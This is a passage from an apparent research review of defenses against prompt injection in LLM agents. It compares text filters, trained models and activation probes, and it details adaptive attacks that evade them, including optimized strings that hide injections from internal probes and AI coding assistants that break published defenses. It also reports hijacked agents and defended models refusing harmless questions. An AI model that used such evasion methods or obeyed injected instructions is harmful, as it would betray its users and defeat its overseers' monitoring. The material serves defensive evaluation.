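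Defenses that never read hidden states can learn the same sort of shortcuts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave models two unrelated harmless questions in one prompt. On a test of general knowledge, a Llama-3 model with StruQ training refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. The undefended model refused 0.5% and 4%. A Mistral model with SecAlign training refused 1% of first questions and 90% of second questions. Attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt, so the models probably learned to distrust whatever comes last. The study did not include Meta-SecAlign, which inserts its training attacks at random positions to avoid this problem.

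They also gave text filters 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 53.9% of them, compared with 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts, but the two sets also differed in other ways. Removing the attack-related words from the 113 prompts gives a better comparison. ProtectAI v2's false alarm rate then fell to 23.8%, and Prompt Guard 2's fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. LakeraGuard's fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so these words explain just a small part of its false alarms.

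The size of the effect varies a lot between tests. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that StruQ models refused 70% to 71% of harmless texts with such words, while Li, Yu and colleagues found rates of 12% to 15%. The higher figures come from just 61 texts. In the same test, SecAlign models refused 45% to 65% of harmless texts about security but under 7% of the others.

Artificial test cases can also make a detector look better than it is. NotInject is a set of harmless prompts seeded with trigger words, and *PIDS-Bench* cites its creators' warning that the set may underestimate false alarms on realistic text. The same caution applies to Kale and Vishwanath's look-alikes, which use a pool of only 80 sentences.

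### Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier

Since matched negatives change only the training data, they can also improve a text filter. Kale and Vishwanath tested this with a simple logistic regression on counts of the words and word pairs in the latest tool output, with common ones given less weight. In familiar applications, matched negatives cut the share of look-alikes it flagged from 81% to 4%.

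The table gives the median share of successful attacks caught with each threshold:

| Detector | Familiar applications: carried-over threshold | Familiar: local threshold | New applications: carried-over threshold | New: local threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 79% | 86% | 80% | 87% |
| Probe with matched negatives | 95% | 94% | 82% | 74% |
| Text classifier, standard data | 96% | 94% | 33% | 99% |
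| Text classifier with matched negatives | 100% | 96% | 38% | 87% |

In familiar applications, the text classifier did at least as well as the probe trained on the same data, without access to a model. In new applications, the better choice depends on how the operator sets the threshold. With matched negatives, the text classifier scored 87% and the probe 74% when the operator set the threshold on local traffic. When the operator carried the threshold over, the probe scored 82% and the text classifier 38%.

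The ranking reverses because a new application changes the scale of the text classifier's scores more than their order. Suppose that in the training applications almost all normal emails score below 0.40 and attacks score around 0.90, so the operator sets the threshold at 0.40. In a new application with unfamiliar vocabulary, normal emails might score below 0.05 and attacks around 0.30. The attacks still score higher than the normal emails, but none reaches 0.40, so the classifier misses them. A threshold of 0.05 would catch them all.

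The real classifier behaved much like this. In new applications, it ranked attacks above their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.92 for the probe. But its scores fell so far that, at the default threshold, it flagged none of the clean twins, look-alikes or plain-text attacks. The probe's scores fell less, so its old threshold was still usable.

The probe's 82% came with more false alarms than intended. In new applications, its carried-over threshold flagged between 1% and 7% of normal tool outputs, depending on the model, instead of the intended 1%. The local threshold reduced this to between 1% and 3%, which helps explain why the probe then caught fewer attacks. The text classifier's scores had dropped so far that its carried-over threshold probably raised very few false alarms, so comparing 82% with 38% overstates the probe's advantage.

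An operator who can collect normal traffic before relying on the detector may therefore be better off with the text classifier, at least against attacks like these. That traffic has to be free or nearly free of attacks. If 1% of it were attacks and they scored highest, a threshold that flagged the top 1% would treat every normal output as safe but miss any later attack that scored lower. The probe is more useful when the operator has to start with a threshold set elsewhere.

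The text classifier's lead also depends on familiar attack wording. Even in new applications, the main test attacks used a formatted block that appeared in the training data. When the same requests came as plain text in new applications, the classifier's AUROC against clean twins fell from 0.99 to 0.78, while the probe scored 0.85. The classifier version trained on standard data probably reached 99% by recognizing the block, since in new applications it ranked most look-alikes above their clean twins.

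All of these comparisons use AgentDojo with a single system prompt. The number of successful attacks in new applications ranged from 111 to 318 per model, so the medians are quite uncertain. Kale and Vishwanath didn't include a larger trained filter such as Prompt Guard 2, which might handle new vocabulary better than word counts do. They also didn't test an attacker who adapts to either detector, for example by rewording the request until the text classifier misses it.

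## Adaptive attacks on filters, spotlighting and trained models

An attacker who can keep revising an injection gets past most filters, prompting defenses and trained models. The broadest evidence comes from a study by Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, released in October 2025 and published at USENIX Security 2026. They attacked 12 defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

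### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

| Type | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO |
| Training | StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, Circuit Breakers |
| Filters | Protect AI, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Secret knowledge | DataSentinel, MELON |

RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, so they matter less for agent hijacking. Attacks on them succeeded at least 96% of the time. Model Armor is Google's commercial filter. MELON, like DataSentinel, depends on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. It runs the agent a second time with a neutral task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls, they probably came from an injection, so MELON raises an alarm.

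None of the 12 defenses reads activations while the model runs. Circuit Breakers comes closest because its training acts directly on hidden states, but no detector reads them after training. The study therefore provides evidence only about black-box defenses.

All the attackers repeat the same loop. They propose an injection, score the result, keep the best candidates and revise them. They differ in what they can see and how many tries they get:

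| Attacker | What it could see | Budget | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | Weights and gradients | About 256,000 queries in a standard run | RPO |
| Reinforcement learning | Outputs, and scores based partly on token probabilities | 32 sessions of five tries per case | RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ, DataSentinel |
| Search guided by a language model | The agent's outputs and any filter's confidence score | Up to 800 queries per scenario | Defenses tested on AgentDojo |
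| People | The agent's reasoning and tool calls | Over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes | Defenses tested on AgentDojo |

For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work and used the same benchmark as the defense's developers. They warn against using the results to rank the 12 defenses.

### Static and adaptive scores

The AgentDojo results allow some comparison between defenses, because those defenses faced the same search attack on the same 80 scenarios. In the table, "static" is the share of scenarios in which AgentDojo's standard attack template worked. "Adaptive" is the share in which the search found at least one working injection within 800 queries.

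| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Adaptive | Meta-SecAlign 70B: static | Adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30% | 100% | 5% | 96% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 1% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 4% | 99% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 6% | 94% | 0% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 4% | 95% | 0% | 75% |
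| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 64% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 4% | 82% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 84% | 0% | 71% |

The most striking contrast is for spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, where the attack success rate rose from 1% with the static template to 99% with the search, but Meta-SecAlign already resisted the template in 95% of scenarios without spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting barely helped even against the static template. Against the search, neither spotlighting nor sandwiching gave much protection on any model except GPT-5 Mini, where spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%.

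Trained models did no better. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search raised it to 96%. StruQ failed in every case Nasr and colleagues tried, though the attacker's goal was only to make the model print a set phrase. StruQ's failure is less surprising because its developers had already found it weak against gradient attacks.

PIGuard resisted the attacks best among the filters, but even with no attack, it cut the share of tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Some of its resistance may come from a detection threshold too strict for any operator to accept.

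Hiding a secret from the attacker didn't help much either. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without any information about how MELON worked, and in 95% with a full description. A reinforcement-learning attacker targeted DataSentinel in a simpler setting without agents, trying to swap one text-classification task for another. DataSentinel missed every attack, and the model did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defense.

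The static and adaptive columns aren't quite comparable, because the static template gets one try and the adaptive search gets up to 800. But successful searches rarely used that many. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defense, 14 with spotlighting or sandwiching, and 46 with PIGuard.

### What the human attackers added

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with 40 AgentDojo challenges. Participants wrote an injection, watched the agent respond and tried again. They didn't know which challenges had a defense. They produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against sandwiching, 123 against the filters in the strictest setting and 69 against MELON.

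Those counts depend on how many people tried. For each defense, participants also attacked the same scenario without it, so the share of submissions that succeeded is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared in all five comparisons, with and without extended thinking:

| Defense | Flash, no defense | Flash, defended | Flash with thinking, no defense | Flash with thinking, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
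| Spotlighting | 28.8% | 43.7% | 10.7% | 21.4% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 4.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 12.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 9.3% | 23.8% | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Protect AI | 2.9% | 4.8% | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| MELON | 2.7% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 2.1% |

Spotlighting probably did not make the agent easier to hijack. Participants chose which challenges to work on, and a $200 prize for the shortest successful injection in each one gave them a reason to keep resubmitting variants of whatever worked. Still, MELON is the only defense that lowered the success rate in both versions of the model. The choice of model mattered more than most of the defenses. On GPT-5 Mini, no more than 1.4% of submissions succeeded in any of these challenges, with or without a defense.

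Both people and the search attacked 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%, but this compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

### Attackers who know the defense

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had given the attacker full access to both the agent and the defense. They tested eight defenses on 100 cases from InjecAgent:

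- three detectors: a trained classifier from Protect AI, a language-model judge, and a filter for improbable text
- four changes to the input: a warning, delimiters, sandwiching and paraphrasing
- further training of the model on attacks it had resisted

Against an agent built on Vicuna-7B, ordinary attacks succeeded 56% of the time without a defense and as little as 12% of the time with one. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense. The trained classifier caught 61% of the ordinary attacks but 1% of the adaptive ones.

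The results for a second agent, based on Llama-3 8B, are harder to interpret. Ordinary attacks on it succeeded only 9% of the time with no defense, yet adaptive attacks again succeeded more than 50% of the time against all six defenses that applied to it. Zhan and colleagues had greatly strengthened the attack as well as adapting it to the defense. Without a matching test of the strengthened attack on the undefended agent, it isn't clear how much each defense hindered the attack. Both models were also small and are now old.

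Exploiting full access to a defense used to require expertise. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, used AI coding assistants such as Claude Code instead. The assistants read the source code of DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT (a system that enforces rules on an agent's tool calls and isolates suspected injections), found the hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks to match. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. The result is especially bad for DataSentinel and MELON, because an operator can keep a particular secret key private but can't hide a published method.

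### Which defenses held in Google's tests

Google's researchers restricted the attacker more realistically in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The attacker didn't know the user's conversation, so a single injection had to work across many conversations. In the main comparison, the injection had to make Gemini 2.0 Flash copy the user's passport number into a shared calendar event. The researchers developed injections on one set of invented conversations and tested them on others.

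They tried eight external defenses against three automated attack methods. One method, TAP, saw only the model's outputs, and the other two also received probabilities. Without a defense, the best injection succeeded in 100% of test conversations. The table gives the highest success rate that any of the three methods achieved, first with injections developed against the undefended model and then with injections developed against the defended one:

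| Defense | Not adapted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Example attacks in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning after the untrusted text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| The model reviews its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Judge that sees the untrusted text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
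| Judge that sees the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Attacks adapted to a defense sometimes succeeded less often than attacks that weren't. Against the judge that sees the untrusted text, adapted injections succeeded 14.8% of the time, while injections written without regard to it succeeded 68.2% of the time. The researchers suspect that some defenses give the attacker's search poor feedback but don't stop a good injection. A real attacker could use either kind of injection, so the higher success rate in each row is the one that matters.

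Only two defenses withstood the attacks. One was a judge that compared the model's response with the user's request and was not shown the attacker's text. This makes the judge much harder to hijack, and a calendar update containing a passport number still looks odd when the user only asked for a summary. The other was a warning not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text. Its position seems to have mattered, because showing the model example attacks before that text helped little.

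This test was easy for both the warning and the classifiers because the attacker always wanted one extra tool call that leaked private data. The researchers say both defenses probably overfit to that setting. The warning could also stop an agent from sharing data that the user wants shared.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool:

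| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Most of the improvement was against Beam Search, which relies on random tokens instead of readable wording. TAP, the attack with the least access, still almost always succeeded with the calendar tool. If Google's researchers had only replayed old attacks, the improvement would have looked much larger, because a set that succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

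Training and the warning worked best together. TAP's success rate in the calendar test was 94.6% with training alone, 10.8% with the warning alone (on Gemini 2.0), and 6.2% with both (on Gemini 2.5). Most of the reduction came from the warning. The two models also differ in other ways, so training may not account for all of the drop from 10.8% to 6.2%.

### Why a static score predicts so little

A static attack may fail because the model itself now resists it. AgentDojo's template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defense, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Even an ineffective defense would therefore get a perfect static score on that model.

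Developers also tend to know the existing attacks when they build a defense. Nasr and colleagues argue that public collections of attacks are so small that a defense can easily overfit to them. They found that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. Most defenses decide whether a piece of text looks or behaves like an injection, but the attacker writes that text and can change how it looks while keeping the same goal. The attacker can't edit the user's request, however. This fits Google's results, where the most robust defense judged the agent's response against the request alone.

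He and colleagues tested seven defenses on Qwen3-4B with static and adaptive attacks. PIGuard had the lowest average attack success rate in the static test, at 3.3%. Under six adaptive attacks its average was 33.8%, slightly worse than the 32.1% with no defense. Prompt sandwiching had a much worse static score than MELON (17.1% against 3.9%) but a better adaptive one (16.3% against 20.8%). Meta-SecAlign did well on both tests, so the static scores had some value. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases, chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable to them, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

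Adding machine-generated attacks to the training data doesn't always make a model more resistant to attack. When He and colleagues trained a model on attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker, the success rate of one unfamiliar type of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The attacker kept producing variations of two templates that worked, much as GPT-Red did in OpenAI's early experiments.

### Are these attackers too strong?

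Anthropic points out that its own tests favor the attacker, and the same is true of Nasr and colleagues' search. The search refined its attacks on the exact scenario, using the agent's output after every attempt and, against filters, a confidence score.

But an attacker who can use the same model and defense can practice in private and send the victim only the finished injection. Google's injections worked on conversations the attacker had never seen, and developing a highly successful one against undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. This is harder if the product has a private filter or extra checks.

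*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, against an attacker with a much smaller budget of at most 12 rounds to improve each injection. It turned three existing benchmarks of agent ability into security tests: AppWorld (personal assistants), VitaBench (customer service) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. An attack counted as successful if the agent requested the malicious tool call, even if the call didn't go through.

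| Defense | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 45.9% | 44.4% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 20.0% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 20.8% | 24.7% | 22.2% |
| DataSentinel | 41.7% | 43.5% | 28.9% |
| MELON | 35.4% | 25.9% | 26.7% |
| PromptArmor | 35.4% | 43.5% | 35.6% |

PromptArmor prompts a language model to detect injections. Against attackers with a small query budget, the two simplest defenses cut attack success by half or more on AppWorld and by nearly half or more on VitaBench. They did much worse against attackers with 800 queries. Even with the small budget, an agent that is still hijacked by a fifth of attacks isn't safe to give unsupervised access to a bank account.

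Wang and colleagues also found that attacks on AppWorld succeeded more often when they altered something the user had asked for, such as the amount of a payment, than when they added a new action. A judge that compares the agent's response with the request would probably miss an altered payment more often than an unexpected email, so Google's 3.0% may not hold for such attacks.

Meta-SecAlign's "adaptive" score depends heavily on the test. The attack success rate was 96% in Nasr and colleagues' search, 12.5% and 5.0% on He and colleagues' two models, and 2.1% on AppWorld. The AppWorld agent completed only 22.9% of its ordinary tasks, so many attacks may have failed simply because the agent did little. An adaptive score is at best a lower limit on what a stronger attacker could achieve.

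### Newer models and higher costs for attackers

Most of the models in these studies are now old, and newer ones resist attacks better, but not completely. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 as agents on AppWorld. All three were more robust than the weaker models in the comparison, but more than 20% of attacks on each still succeeded within the 12-round limit. The agents lacked the extra safeguards a company might add to a product.

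A defense that eventually fails can still make an attack more expensive. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, adding a filter or MELON raised the median number of queries before the first success in every case but one (Prompt Guard 2 on GPT-5 Mini):

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Meta-SecAlign 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 13 | 37 | 58 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 21 | 53.5 | 45 |
| Model Armor | 22 | 70 | 76 |
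| Protect AI | 30 | 61 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 46 | 93 | 82 |
| MELON | 20 | 77 | 110 |

These medians leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate the extra effort. A program can easily make 46 queries instead of 13, but the increase matters more to an attacker who has to send a real email for every attempt and risks discovery each time. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a larger defense.

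Some defenses can delay an attacker for longer. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker talked directly to Gemini 2.5 Pro and tried to extract secrets from its system prompt, with ten attempts per round. An input filter failed after 39 rounds, delimiters after 84, a hierarchy described in the prompt after 247 and sandwiching after 277. These were single runs of a different kind of attack, and several of the researchers work for a company that sells security testing.

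### A defense trained for adaptive attackers

He and colleagues' own defense, RETA, trains the agent to check its next step against the user's request. Training has two stages:

1. An attacker model writes injections against the undefended agent. It earns a reward when an injection works and another when its strategy differs from those already collected. A language model summarizes each strategy, so rewording an old attack earns little.
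2. The agent trains on the successful injections. It earns rewards for not doing the attacker's task, for finishing the user's task, and for its reasoning. The reasoning has to identify any attempt to redirect the agent and justify the next tool call from the user's request alone.

None of six adaptive methods succeeded against RETA in more than 7.5% of the 40 vulnerable AgentDojo cases. Across the 240 attacks on each model, RETA failed 7 times on Qwen3-4B and 9 times on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 30 and 12 times for Meta-SecAlign. RETA's advantage is clear on Qwen3-4B, but the difference of three failures on Llama could easily be chance.

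Both the varied attacks and the reasoning seem to help. For the strongest of the six attacks, a genetic search, the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B was 50.0% after training on static attacks only, 17.5% after training on the generated attacks, and 7.5% with the full method. RETA barely reduced ordinary performance, completing 60.8% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 61.9% for the undefended model. But under adaptive attack, it completed 55.8% of user tasks, compared with 69.2% for Meta-SecAlign. RETA sometimes rejected information in a tool output that it needed for the user's task.

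In some of the remaining failures, the model wrote that the injected task was untrusted and then called the tool that carried it out. These failures look like Dong and colleagues' knowledge–action gap.

RETA has the most promising result here for a defense that uses only training, but it needs a harder test. He and colleagues ran the genetic search with Nasr and colleagues' default settings, and it succeeded in only 57.5% of cases against undefended Qwen3-4B, even though they had picked cases where that model was vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues' version reached 75% to 100% on larger undefended models, so the attacker in the RETA test may have been fairly weak. The test also covered only models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the attacks lasted a single session, so the attacker couldn't plant something in the agent's memory for later.

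## Adaptive attacks on internals-based detectors

Evidence on internals-based detectors is thinner than evidence on text defenses, and it comes from a few small experiments that gave attackers very different amounts of information. Dong and colleagues' probes held up against attackers who could see only whether the agent obeyed. When attackers could also calculate how each edit to the text would change a probe's score, they evaded one set of probes almost completely, halved the catch rate of another and barely affected a third.

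### Attackers who see only the agent's behavior

Dong and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rewrite tool outputs that contained an injection. After each rewrite, they replayed the agent to the end of its run and kept the rewrite if AgentDojo's checker recorded a successful attack. The attack succeeded with 789 of 3,864 rewrites on Qwen3-8B and 535 of 1,641 on Gemma-4-31B, which standard attacks rarely hijack. They then tested their existing probes on 500 successful runs per model and found an AUROC of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B.

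This search tests the agent much more than the probe. Suppose two rewrites both hijack the agent, and the probe scores one at 0.99 and the other at 0.40. An attacker trying to get past the probe would keep the second and build on it. This search would rank them equally, so it did not favor text that the probe misses. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their adaptive attacks optimizes directly against the probe.

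A detector with an AUROC of 0.999 can also score an injection below most harmless moments, and an attacker needs only one such injection. The Qwen3-8B test had 569 moments with an injection and 1,666 without, which makes about 948,000 pairs of one injection and one harmless moment. At 0.999, the harmless moment scores higher in roughly 950 of those pairs. A single injection that scored below 57% of the harmless moments could account for all of these errors, and an attacker who found it could send it to many people.

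Two choices in the test probably make the probes look better than they are. The harmless moments came from the same hijacked runs, so cues such as position in the conversation may have helped the probes. Dong and colleagues also picked the best layer for each model after seeing the results, as they did in their strict test.

The other adaptive attack added a sentence to every injection telling the model not to encode any awareness of the injection. The best probes still reached 1.000 on Qwen3-8B and 0.956 on Gemma-4-31B. It isn't clear that a model could follow such an instruction, so this result shows only that the probes withstand a very simple attack.

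Gupta and Tembey, who work for a security vendor, also strengthened attacks without looking at any detector's score. They adapted Dong and colleagues' probe to single prompts, and it did much worse on their successful attacks. But most of those attacks had worked without strengthening, so this doesn't show that the extra text fooled the probe. More likely, the probe did worse because the harmless cases had the same layout as the attacks, or because the adaptation weakened it.

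Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* tests Attention Tracker in an appendix, using the open model Gemma-2-9B because running the method on Gemini would have been too expensive. Two of the paper's automated methods, Beam Search and Actor Critic, generated attacks on the same model, but the paper doesn't describe tuning them against the tracker. The table compares the tracker with two black-box detectors, including ShieldGemma, a separate classifier. The last column gives the highest false-alarm rate on any single harmless item.

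| Detector | Beam Search attacks caught | Actor Critic attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, strict threshold | 66% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Attention Tracker, loose threshold | 87% | 69% | 10% |
| The model reviews its own response | 88% | 65% | 1.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 91% | 82% | 0% |

Actor Critic generates readable attacks, and at the strict threshold all of them got past the tracker. Both black-box detectors did better at the same or a lower false-alarm rate, which shows that reading a model's internals gives no automatic advantage, even when the attacker ignores the detector. It doesn't show that the black-box detectors are more secure against an attacker who targets them, and Google's adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.0 often got past the self-review.

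### Attackers who see the probe's score

An attacker who can see a probe's score can write several versions of an attack and send the one with the lowest score. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports a test of this method on jailbreaks, with 21 versions to choose from each time. On a Llama model, the probe caught 65% of the chosen versions, and 30% of the attacks succeeded. On a Mistral model, a probe trained for one type of jailbreak caught none of the adaptive attacks. Jailbreaks differ from injections in tool outputs, so these percentages may not apply to injections. The test also allowed only 21 tries, far fewer than the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed against text defenses.

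*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also gives the attacker the probe scores in its adaptive tests. Its two probes, one for exposure and one for obedience, are based on how each attention head divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the untrusted data. BASIS blocks an input only if both scores exceed their thresholds, because the model would resist many injections anyway. In static tests on Qwen3-8B with a sentiment-classification task, the exposure probe alone blocked every attack that the model would have resisted, while the two probes together blocked at most 12.4% of those attacks.

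Blocking only when both probes' scores are high avoids a lot of unnecessary blocking, but it also lets an attacker get through by lowering either score. With the same exposure threshold, the pair can never be harder to evade than the exposure probe alone, because the exposure probe would block everything the pair blocks.

### Attackers with full access

Rahman and Alouani (2026), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections*, attacked TaskTracker, the detector that compares a model's hidden states before and after it reads external text. Their attacker had full access to the model and to all five of TaskTracker's linear probes, each on a different layer. For each model, they computed a single string that would make passages with an injected task look clean to all the probes. The search usually took no more than about 120 rounds. They then added the string to passages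 from a test set of 31,134:

| Result with the string added | Phi-3 3.8B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All five probes miss the injection | 93.91% | 99.63% |
| At least three of the five miss it | 99.79% | 99.99% |

Without the string, at least four of the five probes on Phi-3 had caught 98% of the injections. TaskTracker's near-perfect static scores were therefore no better a guide to its security than the text filters' static scores were to theirs. Probing several layers didn't help much, because one string could fool probes throughout the model.

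To repair the probes, Rahman and Alouani computed more strings against the original ones and retrained the probes on passages containing some of them. They also tried a cheaper-looking alternative, which altered the hidden states directly during training and used no strings. They tested both on ten strings that neither set of probes had seen, using only Phi-3:

| Test on Phi-3 | Original probes | Retrained on strings | Retrained on altered hidden states |
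|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text passed, majority vote | 94.32% | 85.25% | 18.42% |
| Ordinary injections caught, majority vote | 99.74% | 99.47% | 99.98% |
| Injections with new strings caught, majority vote | 0.1–1.6% | 98.8–100% | 49–94% |
| Injections with new strings caught by all five probes | 0–0.2% | 80–99% | 1–49% |

Retraining the probes on strings worked well against the new strings, but false alarms on clean passages rose from 5.7% to 14.8% under a majority vote. The retrained probe on the earliest layer flagged almost every clean passage, so a clean passage usually passed only if at least three of the other four probes classified it correctly. Removing that probe and choosing a new voting rule might reverse part of the increase.

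But the new strings differed little from the training strings, since Rahman and Alouani computed both in the same way and against the same original probes. A real attacker would target the repaired probes. Rahman and Alouani tried this too and say that finding a string that worked was very difficult, but they don't report how many attempts they made or how often they succeeded. Given how often text defenses have looked strong in their developers' own tests, a second team should try to break the repair before anyone relies on it.

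### Does hiding from a probe spoil the attack?

Rahman and Alouani say that an adaptive attacker has to both evade the probes and keep the injection working, but their success rates measure only evasion. The string changed the model's hidden states at many layers, so it may also have stopped the model from doing the injected task.

Whether an attacker can evade a probe and still hijack the model depends on how closely the probe tracks the part of the hidden state that controls the model's behavior. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the model follows an injected instruction when the first is above 1. A probe adds the two numbers and raises an alarm when the total is above 2. It catches an attack at (1.5, 1.5), which scores 3.0. If the attacker can lower the second number to 0.3, the score falls to 1.8 and the probe raises no alarm, but the model still follows the instruction. If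 the probe read only the first number, with a threshold of 1, any change that avoided the alarm would also stop the attack.

A probe trained to detect whether an agent has been exposed to an injection won't necessarily measure what matters for hijacking. A probe trained to predict whether the agent will obey the injection might come closer, although obedience is harder to predict than exposure.

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the developers of InstructDetector) tested a probe that should be unusually hard to evade in this way. They first looked for the layer at which they could change whether Qwen3-4B, acting as a customer-service chatbot, obeyed an injection. In cases where it obeyed, they replaced its hidden state at one layer with the average from cases where it had resisted. This had little effect through layer 18 of 36, but at layer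 24 it made the model resist about 90% of the time.

A linear probe at layer 24 had an AUROC of 0.993 in distinguishing injections from harmless questions that used words common in injections, compared with 0.709 for ProtectAI's text classifier. The layer-24 probe also caught every injection disguised in any of five ways, such as by encoding the text. A probe on the first layer caught only 13.3% of the injections that replaced letters with numbers.

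Wen, Liu and colleagues then gave an attacker full access and two goals, to lower the probe's score and to keep the model obedient. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of injections the probe caught fell from 100% to 48%. They report that the model stayed compliant, though they give no obedience rate. So the attacker could partly evade even a probe at a layer with strong influence over the model's behavior without giving up the model's obedience. The probe still caught far more injections than TaskTracker's original probes did under attack, but the models, attacks and detectors all differed, so the added goal of keeping the model obedient may not be the reason.

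Another of their experiments shows that it can be hard to keep the model following injected instructions. They computed a string to make the injections succeed more often, with no probe to evade, but on new prompts only 10% of the injections succeeded, compared with 28% without a string. Rahman and Alouani's strings could also have made injections less successful without anyone noticing.

Zou and colleagues got the best result for the defender. Their full-access attacker tried to get injections past PIShield and also make the target model give the attacker's answer. In samples of 100 cases from each of four benchmarks, PIShield missed 2% of the injections on one benchmark and none on the other three. They suggest that the two goals may conflict, because making the text better at steering the model also makes it easier to detect. This is plausible for PIShield because it checks the external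 text for an instruction, and an attacker can't easily remove every sign of an instruction and still have the model follow it.

However, a failed search is weak evidence that no such text exists. The attack ran for 100 rounds per case with a standard method, and Nasr and colleagues found that methods of this type are unreliable. Zou and colleagues also don't report how often the target model obeyed. Running the same search with evasion as its only goal would help explain PIShield's result. If the search succeeded easily, the likely explanation would be the conflict between the two goals. If it still failed, the search might be too weak, or PIShield might be hard to fool.

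The two goals may also conflict less in agents than in chatbots. When Wen, Liu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on agent tasks, shifting a single hidden state toward the resistant average affected its decision no more than a random shift did. Probes detected injections perfectly, but their AUROC for predicting whether the model would obey was only 0.72 on InjecAgent (62 attack cases) and 0.54 on AgentDojo (24 cases). If an agent decides over several steps, an attacker may have more room to keep one hidden state looking harmless while still influencing the agent's later actions.

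### Can an attacker target a probe without seeing it?

All three full-access attacks used the weights of both the model and the probe. An outsider attacking a closed product has neither, which is the strongest practical argument for internals-based detectors. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the attacker can download the model but may not have the probe.

Rahman and Alouani's repair experiment gives some evidence about that second case. They computed the ten test strings against the original probes, not the ones retrained on altered hidden states. The retrained probes flagged 82% of clean passages, but for seven of the ten strings they flagged a smaller share of the passages with injections. The strings therefore helped to hide injections from probes that the attacker had never targeted. All the probes read the same model and had similar training data, so keeping only the probe's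 weights secret may offer limited protection.

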